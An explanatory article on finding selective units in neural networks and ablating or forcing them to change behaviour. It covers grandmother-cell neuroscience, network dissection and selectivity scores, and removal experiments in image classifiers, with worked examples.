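# Finding selective units in neural networks and editing them to control behaviour

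## Units, selectivity and the idea of editing a network

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a translation, by passing numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets its rules by adjusting millions of internal numbers, or billions in a large language model, until the outputs are right often enough. The resulting numbers are hard for a person to read, but some parts of a trained network become active for things people have words for, such as trees, the past tense or French text. Over the past decade or so, researchers have identified such parts and switched them off or turned them up to see whether the network's behaviour changes as each part's label suggests it should. Some researchers wanted to know how networks work and others wanted to control them, but the two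 groups have mostly shared their methods.

### A network small enough to work out by hand

The part of the network in question is usually a unit. A unit multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum. In many designs, it first replaces a negative sum with zero. The number a unit passes on for a given input is its activation. The next layer multiplies that activation by further weights, called the unit's outgoing weights.

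What counts as one unit varies a little with the design. In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, a unit is a channel, which is one small filter that slides across the whole picture. Its activation is a map of numbers, one for each position. For language networks, in their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) count any single number in the output of any component as a unit. By that definition, one layer of the base version of BERT, a language model from Google, has 768 units.

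Suppose a network sorts photographs into "forest" and "street", and its last layer before the output has three units. The table gives their activations on two photographs and their weights to the two output scores. The network chooses the label with the higher score.

| Unit | Activation, forest photo | Activation, street photo | Weight to "forest" | Weight to "street" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (trees) | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
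| B (green texture) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C (cars) | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

On the forest photo, the forest score is 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 5 and the street score is 0. On the street photo, the forest score is −2 and the street score is 6, so the network classifies both photos correctly.

Setting unit A to zero on the forest photo lowers the forest score from 5 to 3, but the network still answers "forest" because unit B carries enough of the same information. On the street photo, setting unit A to 4, its value on the forest photo, raises the forest score from −2 to 0. The score would have to exceed 6 for the network to answer "forest", which would require setting unit A above 16, four times its value on the forest photo.

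If $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is its outgoing weight to output $k$, the score for output $k$ is $s_k = \sum_j w_{jk} a_j$, and changing one activation by $\Delta a_j$ changes the score by $w_{jk}\,\Delta a_j$. Real networks usually have more layers between the unit and the output, each with its own cut-offs, so one multiplication is not enough to calculate the change in the score. Researchers have to change the activation, run the network and measure the score.

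### Why a selective unit looks like a switch

Unit A is selective for trees, meaning that its activation is higher when the picture contains trees than when it contains other things. Researchers have several formulas for how much higher, but they all use only the activations, shown in the two left-hand columns of numbers in the table, and not the outgoing weights. If both of unit A's outgoing weights were zero, it would be just as selective, but changing its activation would not affect the output.

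The central doubt about this approach is that a unit that responds to trees may not control how the network handles trees, though it is easy to assume that it does. Editing units still has practical advantages over retraining. Retraining a network to change one habit takes data and computing time, and it changes weights throughout the network in ways nobody can list afterwards. A person can write down, read and undo an edit to twenty units. Such an edit also works while the network is running, and Sajjad and colleagues suggest using it to reduce bias in a model's output on attributes such as race and gender.

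### The idea's origin in neuroscience

The practice of describing a cell by what makes it fire comes from physiology. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, put fine tungsten electrodes into the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and recorded one cell at a time while they shone spots and slits of light into the eye. One cell fired strongly at a narrow vertical slit and not at all at a horizontal one, because light on a central strip excited the cell, light on either side inhibited it, and only a vertical slit covered the strip and missed the sides. This explains the cell's response by its input, but such recordings don't show what the rest of the brain does with the firing.

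Others soon extended the idea to whole objects and people. Charles Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces it to the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski, who in 1967 proposed "gnostic" units: single cells for faces, hands or places, grouped in patches of cortex. Konorski predicted that destroying a patch would abolish recognition of its category. Around 1969, Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT a made-up story in which a surgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, and removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel. Afterwards Portnoy remembers his father, and he remembers a red dress moving around the house but not who wore it. He can still conceive of mothers in general. The surgeon then moves on to grandmothers, and "grandmother cell" became the name for a neuron that responds only to one specific, complex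 thing.

The story is a joke, but it fairly describes the goal of editing a network, which is to remove one concept and leave related ones untouched. Horace Barlow made the serious version of the idea in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), where he proposed that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Much later, researchers found "Jennifer Aniston neurons", cells in the human temporal lobe that fired at different pictures of the actress. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* describes how the researchers recorded from single neurons in awake patients for days at a time.

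Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, argues that the grandmother cell idea explained very little. In her view, it appealed to people because it matched common sense about concepts and seemed like something they could find, but nobody supplied the mechanism needed to turn a description of responses into an account of causes.

Some neuroscientists did test whether selective neurons affect perception and decisions. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of electrical stimulation experiments, warn that a neuron may carry information that later stages never use. For example, cells in visual cortex respond consistently to certain mismatches between the two eyes' images that give the viewer no coherent sense of depth. Finding out whether a cell's firing matters requires interfering with it. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity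 Conjunctions* summarises stimulation experiments showing that neurons selective for direction of motion or for depth contribute to what monkeys perceive. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* describes mixed results on whether decisions need a parietal area whose neurons track a decision as it forms.

Thomas and French (2016) made the most direct attack on the switch idea in *Grandmother cells*. They imagine a machine that measures a customer's health and serves pie, salad, noodles or steak, with a lamp that turns red for pie, green for salad and so on. The lamp's colour always predicts the meal, but removing the lamp doesn't change what the machine serves. They argue that a grandmother cell could fit into a brain in three ways. It could have no effect on the output, like the lamp. It could be a bottleneck that nearly all the information has to pass through,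 in which case losing a few cells would stop the brain from recognising one familiar person. Or it could contribute to the output alongside many less selective cells that are sufficient without it. They think the third arrangement is the most likely, and it roughly describes unit A's role on the forest photo.

Thomas and French's main evidence comes from an earlier experiment in which a monkey told pictures of trees from other pictures while electrodes recorded from 219 of its neurons. A pattern-sorting program could tell from the recordings alone, 83% of the time, whether the monkey had seen a tree. Leaving out the 57 neurons that responded to only one of the two categories made no significant difference, whereas leaving out 49 that responded to both but preferred one made the program much less accurate. This is weaker support than Thomas and French take it to be, because the researchers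 left the 57 neurons out of the analysis only, and the monkey could still use them. The experiment shows that the other cells carried enough information to tell trees from non-trees, but not which cells the monkey relied on.

### From brains to trained networks

Researchers studying artificial networks adopted both the measurements and the hopes of neuroscience. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe measuring selectivity as a practice imported from neuroscience, and Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, compare the "cat neurons" of image networks to the Jennifer Aniston neurons of the brain. Such units fit what the online journal Distill calls the original narrative of deep learning, in which each unit builds a more abstract and meaningful feature out of the features in the layer before, much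 as Konorski had imagined for the cortex. Sajjad and colleagues list examples from language networks: units that follow a word's position in the sentence, units active inside quotation marks or brackets, and units for words that intensify a sentiment.

Artificial networks are also far better than brains for testing whether such units have any effect. An electrode excites whatever cells are near its tip. In a network, researchers can read every activation exactly, set any of them to any value, repeat this on thousands of inputs and then undo the changes.

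The two basic edits are ablation and forcing on. Ablation removes a unit's influence by fixing its activation, usually at zero, without changing the weights. Zero is conventional but not always neutral. If a unit's activation is near 5 on every input, the later layers have adjusted to that value during training, so setting it to zero is itself a disturbance. Forcing on means setting the activation to a chosen high value, or adding to it, whatever the input. For both edits, the intended change in behaviour is the target effect, and any other change is a side effect.

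*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether units that are active on trees play a causal role or are only spuriously correlated with them. The network in the experiment generates pictures of churches and their surroundings, and nobody had taught it the concept of a tree. The researchers ranked the 512 units of one layer by how closely each matched the trees in the pictures, then ablated the top 20. Over 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, which is the target effect. Buildings stayed as they were, so there was no side effect on them. Nearly half of the tree area survived, so the network did not rely on these 20 units alone to make trees.

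A figure like 53.3% needs a baseline. Most networks get worse at most things when enough units are removed, so ablating any 20 units might reduce trees. The usual check is a random-unit control, which ablates the same number of units, picked at random from the same layer, and compares the results. If the random set reduces trees about as much, the selectivity of the chosen units doesn't explain the drop. This comparison can also make the chosen units look more important than they are, because a randomly picked unit may be nearly inactive on the inputs in question, and setting it to zero would then change little. A stricter control would match the size of the change as well as the number of units.

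### Three questions that come apart

Much of the disagreement over selective units comes from treating three questions as one.

Recording a unit's activity is enough to determine whether it responds to a concept. One shows the network many inputs and notes when the unit is active, as Hubel and Wiesel did with slits of light.

Testing whether the trained network uses a unit requires an intervention, and a negative result needs careful interpretation. Ablating unit A did not change the answer on the forest photo, but it lowered the forest score by 2. If unit B had already been removed, the answer would have stayed "forest" only because of unit A. An experimenter who removes one unit at a time and checks only the final answer could conclude that neither unit matters.

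Editing a finished network cannot show whether it needed to learn selective units at all. As Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with that unit present. A network may depend heavily on its tree unit simply because training happened to put the information there, while another network, with the same information spread thinly over a hundred units, might sort photographs just as well. Testing this requires training that other network.

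## Response measurements: how units are scored and labelled

Finding out what a unit responds to requires a set of inputs, labels for the concepts each input contains, and a formula that turns the unit's activations into a score. Changing any of these can change the result, and some popular formulas give high scores to units that would be very poor detectors of the concept.

### Network dissection step by step

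The best-known procedure for image networks is network dissection. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced it with a collection of labelled photographs covering 1,197 concepts. In their 2020 study of tree units and other units, Bau and colleagues replaced the labelled photographs with a segmentation model, which is a separate network that marks the pixels showing each concept. Their version works as follows:

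1. Run the network on thousands of pictures that it did not see in training, and record each unit's activation map. In the layer discussed below, the map is a grid of 14 × 14 numbers.
2. Find the value that only the top 1% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every picture. This value is the unit's threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture, filling the gaps between grid points with intermediate values.
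4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds the threshold. The marked pixels are the unit's mask.
5. Compare the mask with the pixels that show each concept, and compute the intersection over union (IoU) across all the pictures.
6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, and drop the label if that IoU is below 4%.

If $M$ is the set of pixels in the mask and $C$ is the set of pixels that show the concept, then

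$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M \cup C|}.$$

Bau and colleagues applied this to VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They scored the 512 units of its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, against 1,825 concepts. The units that passed the cut-off matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, and some concepts matched several units.

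One of them, unit 150, matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 9.0%. The training labels included airfields, hangars and runways, but not aeroplanes. To check the match, Bau and colleagues used the unit as an aeroplane detector on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes, two of which are kinds of aeroplane. They labelled a picture "aeroplane" whenever the highest number in the unit's map exceeded 23.4. This gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of aeroplane pictures labelled correctly and the share of other pictures labelled correctly.

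The threshold limits how high an IoU can go, so 9.0% is less poor than it looks beside that figure. The threshold is set so that a unit's mask covers 1% of all pixels. If a concept covers 5% of pixels and the mask lies wholly inside it, the shared area is 1% and the combined area is 5%, so the IoU is only 20% even though every marked pixel shows the concept. The IoU is also limited when a concept covers less area than the mask. If aeroplanes cover 0.2% of pixels, a mask that includes every aeroplane must still put four fifths of its area on other things, and the IoU again cannot exceed 20%. By the same arithmetic, no unit can pass the 4% cut-off for a concept that covers more than 25% of pixels or less than 0.04%.

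The top 1% is also only a convention. The 2017 version used the top 0.5%, which halves the highest possible IoU for a concept covering 5% of pixels to 0.10. For image generators, *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) chose a separate threshold for each pair of unit and concept to make the mask as informative as possible about the concept. One unit in a generator of dining rooms then matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. This is nearly four times unit 150's score, but the two aren't directly comparable because their maximum possible scores differ. The segmentation model also adds errors, since its average IoU on objects is only 23.4%.

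### Comparing average activations

Researchers who know what each picture shows, but not where, can compare averages instead. They reduce a unit's map to one number per picture, usually the mean or the maximum, and average that number over each class. The class selectivity index is then

$$\frac{m_1 - m_2}{m_1 + m_2},$$

where $m_1$ is the unit's mean activation for its preferred class and $m_2$ is its mean for all other classes. It runs from 0 to 1 as long as activations cannot be negative. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, credit it to Ari Morcos and colleagues.

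The index depends only on the ratio of the two means, not on their size. A unit with means of 3 and 1 has an index of 2/4, or 0.5, and a unit with means of 0.03 and 0.01 has an index of 0.02/0.04, which is also 0.5. The size matters when planning an edit, because if the two units have equal outgoing weights, ablating the stronger one changes the sums in the next layer a hundred times as much.

Gale and colleagues found further problems with the index when they scored about 5,200 units of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. A unit that is active on only one picture gets a perfect index of 1 for that picture's class. A unit that responds strongly to every picture can score as low as 0.06, even if one class always activates it slightly more than the others. The index can also be high for several classes at once. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common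 class among its strongest responses was orangutans. Volunteers saw dogs in artificial pictures designed to activate another unit as much as possible. The photograph that activated this unit most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest index was "monitor".

One remedy is to score each concept against the others. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, do this with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about whether a concept is present. They define a unit's selectivity for concept $j$ as that concept's share of the total:

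$$\text{selectivity}_j = \frac{I_j}{\sum_c I_c},$$

where $I_c$ is the mutual information between the unit and concept $c$. A unit that is equally informative about maypoles and chainsaws can score at most 0.5 for either.

One drawback, as Knauer and colleagues point out, is that the score depends on how many concepts are on the list. Suppose a unit's mutual information is 0.20 for one diagnosis and 0.05 for every other. With three other diagnoses on the list, its selectivity is 0.20/0.35, or 0.57. With 23 others, the same unit's selectivity is 0.20/1.35, or 0.15.

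Their test case was TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, which they ran on the records of emergency patients. To check whether a score could be due to chance, they shuffled the diagnoses among the patients many times and counted how often the shuffled data scored as high as the real data. Fewer than 1% of units were both significantly informative about a diagnosis and significantly selective for it. An earlier paper, *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026), used a related score based on each unit's rank among all the units. The highest selectivity was 0.73, and the paper concluded that none of the units were grandmother cells. One unit ranked first out of 2,304 for transport accidents, yet its selectivity for them was only 0.30. So the top-ranked unit for a concept may be far from specific to it, and editing that unit could easily affect other concepts.

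### Scores for language units

In text, researchers can score a unit on each token, which is a word or piece of a word. The simplest way is to use the unit as a classifier. They choose a threshold, predict a label such as "French" or "past tense" for every token where the unit's activation exceeds it, and compare the predictions with the true labels.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, a comparison of 18 ways to score a unit's label, list F1 as one measure that researchers have used for language units. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that have the property with the share of tokens with the property that the unit flags. It is closely related to the IoU, because

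$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}.$$

The two therefore always put units in the same order. Unit 150's IoU of 0.09 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.17.

Average precision does not require choosing a threshold. The researcher ranks all tokens from highest activation to lowest and, at each token that has the property, calculates the share of tokens up to that point that have it. The score is the average of those shares. If the order is French, French, English, French, English, the shares at the three French tokens are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision for French is 0.92. A unit with random activations would score about the property's frequency in the text, so a score of 0.5 is far above chance if one token in a thousand has the property, but about chance level if half of them do.

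For units that are specific to one language, a common choice is entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. Suppose a unit is active on 30% of French tokens, 1% of English tokens and 1% of German tokens. Dividing each rate by their sum gives shares $p_l$ of about 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03, and the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_l p_l \log_2 p_l \approx 0.40 \text{ bits}.$$

A unit that is equally active in all three languages has an entropy of 1.58 bits, so low entropy means high selectivity. Like the class selectivity index, this score doesn't depend on the size of the signal. Rates of 0.3%, 0.01% and 0.01% give the same 0.40 bits, although such a unit is almost never active. A search for low-entropy units therefore also needs a minimum rate of activity.

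Labels for units in language models can also be whole phrases. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI scored such labels by giving each one to a language model, which used it to predict the unit's activation on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

### False alarms when a concept is rare

Unit 150 can have a balanced accuracy of 85.6% even if most of the pictures it flags don't show an aeroplane. Two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes, so a sample of 100,000 pictures with equal numbers from each class contains 200 aeroplanes. If the unit flags 85.6% of the aeroplanes and rejects 85.6% of the other pictures, it flags 171 aeroplanes and about 14,370 other pictures. Only 1.2% of the flagged pictures would then show an aeroplane.

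In general, if a concept has frequency $\pi$, and a unit accepts a share $r$ of the inputs with the concept and rejects a share $s$ of the rest, the share of flagged inputs that contain the concept is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)(1-s)}.$$

When $\pi$ is small, the share of flagged pictures that show aeroplanes depends mostly on $s$. Balanced accuracy doesn't determine this share, because it gives only the average of $r$ and $s$. If unit 150 accepted 72% of aeroplanes and rejected 99.2% of other pictures, its balanced accuracy would still be 85.6%, but about 15% of the flagged pictures would show aeroplanes. In a test set that is half aeroplanes, the unit would look excellent with either pair of rates.

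Gale and colleagues found this pattern in AlexNet. Of the 60 photographs that activated one unit most strongly, 59 showed monarch butterflies, and the unit's class selectivity index was 0.92. The unit easily met an earlier criterion for object detectors, which required more than 75% of a unit's top pictures to show the same thing. But the collection contained 1,241 monarch photographs. Only 5% of them were in the top 60, and 72 monarch photographs did not activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold to the point of best balanced accuracy, about 91%, includes most of the monarch photographs, but nearly every picture above the threshold shows something else. Gale and colleagues put the share of false alarms at over 99%, though their counts imply slightly less.

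Gale and colleagues also tested units that network dissection had labelled "bus" in a VGG-16 scene classifier, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. The best unit, judged by its strongest responses, had 53 bus photographs in its top 100. It was active on 99% of the bus photographs, but also on 49% of the others. The researchers conclude that such units are not object detectors.

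This seems right if "detector" means a reliable way to find buses, but 53 out of 100 is almost 180 times the frequency of buses in the collection. ImageNet also gives each photograph one label, for its main object, so some of the apparent false alarms may have a bus in the background. Gale and colleagues call the choice of standard a matter of terminology. For editing, the 49% may matter more than whether the unit is called a detector, because ablating it would change its activation on about half of the photographs without a bus. These changes would usually be smaller than on photographs with a bus, but each could cause a side effect.

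### Checking the labels

One way to check a label is to ask people whether it fits. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, showed raters the image patches that most activated each unit of an AlexNet scene classifier and asked whether the label described most of them. They tested only units that people had already been able to describe. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written labels. In the earliest layer, where units respond to simple colours and textures, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human-written ones.

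The supplement to *GAN Dissection* describes a similar check on a generator of living rooms. Between five and nine people described each of 512 units in one or two words, and for 201 units at least half used the same word. The method gave a confident label to 154 of those 201. Its label matched the people's word for 104 of the 154, and most of the other labels named something similar, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". Raters judged 149 of the 154 labels accurate.

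That is a success rate of 97%, but the 149 units are only 29% of the layer. People did not agree on a word for the other 311 units, so the check does not test any labels the method gave them. Many of the 47 unlabelled units probably responded to something outside the method's vocabulary. One responded to the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures. The five labels were rejected because people saw only a unit's 20 strongest pictures, while the method used 1,000. In one case, the top 20 showed mostly sofas, but over the larger sample the unit was mostly active on ceilings.

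The ceiling unit points to a weakness in the human check, because strong responses alone don't show when a label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a unit that is active only on pets. Their six test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Proposed label | Share of active pictures that fit the label | Share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit | IoU |
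|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raters who see only the top pictures are estimating the first column of scores, which doesn't penalise labels that are too broad, so "animal" does as well as "pet". The second column has the opposite bias, towards labels that are too narrow, and gives "dog" the same score as "pet". Only the IoU is highest for the correct label, "pet".

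Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for scores. The missing labels test deletes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds wrong labels at random until the concept is twice as common, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. They tried 18 scores on units from vision and language models and on idealised units. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every test. The five that passed were IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and one form of average precision. The form that ranks inputs by the unit's activation, as in the French example, narrowly failed because it fell noticeably for only 89.5% of units in one test.

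The kind of balanced accuracy that Bau and colleagues reported for unit 150 failed the missing labels test, falling noticeably for only 64% of real units. In the sample of 100,000 pictures, removing the labels from 100 of the 200 aeroplanes lowers balanced accuracy by only about 0.0004. The unit still accepts 85.6% of the aeroplanes that keep their labels, and the other 100 join a pool of 99,800 pictures, where they hardly change the rejection rate. The difference between a unit's two mean activations, the numerator of the class selectivity index, failed the same test for much the same reason.

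The correlation score for language units passed when the inputs were sampled at random, but failed when half of them were chosen because they drew a unit's strongest responses, a shortcut that Bills and colleagues had used. This shortcut makes the score behave more like the first column of the table.

Even a sound score needs enough data. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a measured score can lie from its true value. For IoU, with a list of $|C|$ concepts and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the error is at most

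$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of independent inputs on which the unit is active or the concept is present. With 1,825 concepts and 95% confidence, keeping the error below 0.02 takes an $n$ of about 14,000. This is a worst-case figure, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent inputs, so a million pixels may be worth far fewer. Rare concepts are harder because most inputs do not count towards $n$.

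Yan and colleagues also tested whether labels are stable. They drew 100 random resamples of the test pictures, labelled each unit on every resample, and kept the unit's most frequent labels until these covered at least 95 of the 100 runs. Network dissection gave fairly stable labels for a ResNet-50 classifier. CLIP-Dissect, which takes its labels from a model that links pictures to text, gave more varied and abstract ones, such as "fostering". The statistical guarantee for these sets of labels holds only if the right concept is among the candidates and beats every other candidate by a clear margin. Resampling cannot test the first condition. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray unit that appears to respond to cloudy lungs but actually responds to one hospital's markings. If every cloudy lung in the collection came from that hospital, the unit would get the same wrong label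 on every resample.

### What response data leave open

Zhou and colleagues showed that the labels of a layer's units can change greatly with little effect on the network's accuracy. They replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of the same units, chosen so that the next layer could undo the mixing exactly. The altered network can therefore give the same answer as the original on every picture. Network dissection found 80% fewer distinct concepts among the mixtures. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers from scratch, accuracy was 51.7% with the mixtures and 51.9% with the original units.

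They took the drop as evidence that single units are special, since random directions rarely match a concept as well as single units do. That is a good reason to look for concepts in single units first. But the experiment also shows that a layer can lose most of its labels while the network sorts photographs as well as before, so we can learn little about how the network reaches its answers from the number of labelled units.

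None of the scores in this section measures how a unit's activation affects the output. Even in a generator, where units activate before the image exists, a unit that matches trees may only be active alongside the units that produce them.

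## Removal experiments in image classifiers

To test directly whether selective units matter in an image classifier, researchers score each unit's selectivity, ablate the unit, and count how many more images the network gets wrong. The first large experiments seemed to contradict each other, mostly because some researchers counted errors over all classes together and others counted them separately for each class.

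### Selectivity and overall damage

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, ablated units one at a time in classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and photographs (ImageNet). For each unit, they calculated the class selectivity index and how much ablating it raised the network's loss, a measure of error on test pictures. They compared the two using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both measures rank the units in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

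The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm done by removing it was 0.095 for the digit network, so selectivity barely predicted a unit's importance. For the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less harm than removing an unselective one. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, too, selective units were no more important than others. Measuring selectivity with mutual information instead of the index gave similar results.

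Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalization, a common technique that keeps each unit's activations in a standard range during training, made units less selective and networks more robust to ablation. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network. The ablation results don't establish this, since batch normalization changes much else besides selectivity. They noted that they had tested only selectivity for whole classes, and that units selective for features might behave differently.

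The damage depends on the value at which a unit is fixed. Morcos and colleagues used zero, after finding in CIFAR-10 networks that fixing units at their mean activation did more damage. This is surprising, because the mean is the constant with the smallest average squared difference from a unit's activations. One possible reason is that these units output zero whenever their summed input is negative. A unit that outputs 10 on one picture in ten and 0 on the rest has a mean of 1, a value it never takes. Fixing it at 1 changes the next layer's input on every picture, while fixing it at 0 changes that input on only one in ten.

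Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, could not consistently reproduce the difference in small fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The constant that did less damage varied with the layer, the training method and the order in which units were removed. Damage figures are therefore hard to compare between studies that use different constants. The removal experiments on convolutional networks described below all use zero.

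### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test but measured accuracy on each class separately. In one network, an AlexNet that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, they removed a unit in the last convolutional layer that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom".

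The two results fit together because every class had the same number of test photographs. If $\Delta_k$ is the change in accuracy on class $k$, the overall change is the plain average

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{365}\sum_{k=1}^{365}\Delta_k.$$

Overall accuracy is averaged over 365 classes, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. Even a fall from 100% to 0% in one class would lower it by only 0.27 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms together lose 38 points, which lowers the average by 0.10 points, roughly half of the 0.2-point drop caused by removing the bed unit. The rest is the net result of smaller losses, and a few gains, in other classes.

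Many units in that layer were like the bed unit. For more than half of them, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, and removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. Removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one point.

Looking only at the worst-hit class somewhat exaggerates the damage, because one of the 365 classes will do worst by chance alone. Suppose an ablation changed 2% of the answers at random, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. With 200 test photographs per class, a typical class would gain or lose about one percentage point, and the worst-hit class would lose about three. A three-point loss is well short of 10, but comparing the ablation with another edit to the same layer is still useful.

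Zhou and colleagues used random directions for this comparison. A direction is a weighted combination of units. If $a$ is the list of a layer's activations at one position and $q$ is a direction of length 1, removing the direction leaves

$$a' = a - (q \cdot a)\,q.$$

If $q$ has only one non-zero weight, this is the same as setting one unit to zero. To remove a random direction, the researchers rotated the layer's activations at random, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero and rotated the result back. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, removing a unit reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. The difference in overall accuracy was far smaller.

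Removing rotated directions is a stricter control than ablating random units. A rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared activations, so a full set of rotated directions removes as much squared activation, on average, as the units do. Larger edits therefore can't by themselves explain why removing units does more damage. The extra damage suggests that this network keeps some of its class information in single units, which fits the earlier finding that random mixtures of units match fewer concepts.

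Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that removing highly selective units damaged overall accuracy less than removing less selective ones, but found that it did more damage to the worst-hit class. Class selectivity predicted this damage better than a unit's IoU with a visual concept did. They then trained a simple program on three copies of the network to predict, from a unit's scores, which class its removal would damage most. On two other copies, it was right for about 38% of units, whether it used class selectivity or IoU scores.

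That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, and some of the wrong answers may have named a related class, such as "bedroom" instead of "youth hostel". But anyone using the scores to plan an edit would be wrong about the main effect for six units out of ten.

Zhou and colleagues used a greedy search to choose groups of units to remove. For each class, they repeatedly removed whichever remaining unit lowered accuracy on that class most. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect. Because the search picks the most damaging unit at each step, it is bound to do more damage than random removal. The result shows that a few units can account for much of a class's accuracy, but not that measuring selectivity would have identified them.

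Training also affects how much a class depends on single units. Zhou and colleagues trained the network with dropout, switching off a random half of the units in its last convolutional layer at each training step. Removing any one unit from that layer then did much less damage to the class it affected most. Fewer units matched a concept, and single units in the layer before became more important.

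### Removing or keeping twenty units

Bau and colleagues tested how few units a class depends on, using the VGG-16 scene classifier that contains the aeroplane unit. They measured how well it distinguished each class from all the others in a balanced test, where guessing scores 50%. It scored 81.4% for ski resorts. They then removed the 512 units in the last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by how much this score fell. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

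| Units removed | Ski resort against other classes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| Top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Score for guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The two columns of scores are on different scales. In the ski resort test, the intact network scored 31.4 points above guessing, and removing 20 units took away 27.9 of those points, or 89%. The 0.7-point fall over all classes also matters. The test set had 36,500 photographs, 100 from each class, so 0.7% is about 256 correct answers. At most 100 of those can be ski resorts, so more than half of the lost answers were side effects on other classes, perhaps ones that also tend to show snow, mountains or trees.

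The reverse test kept only the top 20 units, which were almost enough to tell ski resorts from other scenes. As with the aeroplane unit, though, a good balanced score doesn't guarantee a reliable detector, because a network that accepted every ski resort and 44.6% of all other photographs would also score 77.7%.

The results for the ski resort class were typical. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each class in turn, the average score fell to 53.0%, but it fell by only 3.6 points when they kept those 20 and removed the rest.

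These experiments are often the best available evidence that a few meaningful units control a class, but Bau and colleagues ranked the units by measured damage, not by selectivity. They ranked them on training photographs and ran the final test on new ones, so the result is not an accident of the test set. Still, units that each lower the ski resort score when removed alone will usually lower it when removed together. The more informative results are how few units it took and how little the other 492 contributed. The experiment doesn't show that someone who knew only the units' labels would have chosen the same 20. Selectivity could be tested by ranking the units by their IoU with snow, or by their class selectivity for ski resorts, removing the top 20, and comparing the damage with that from the original 20.

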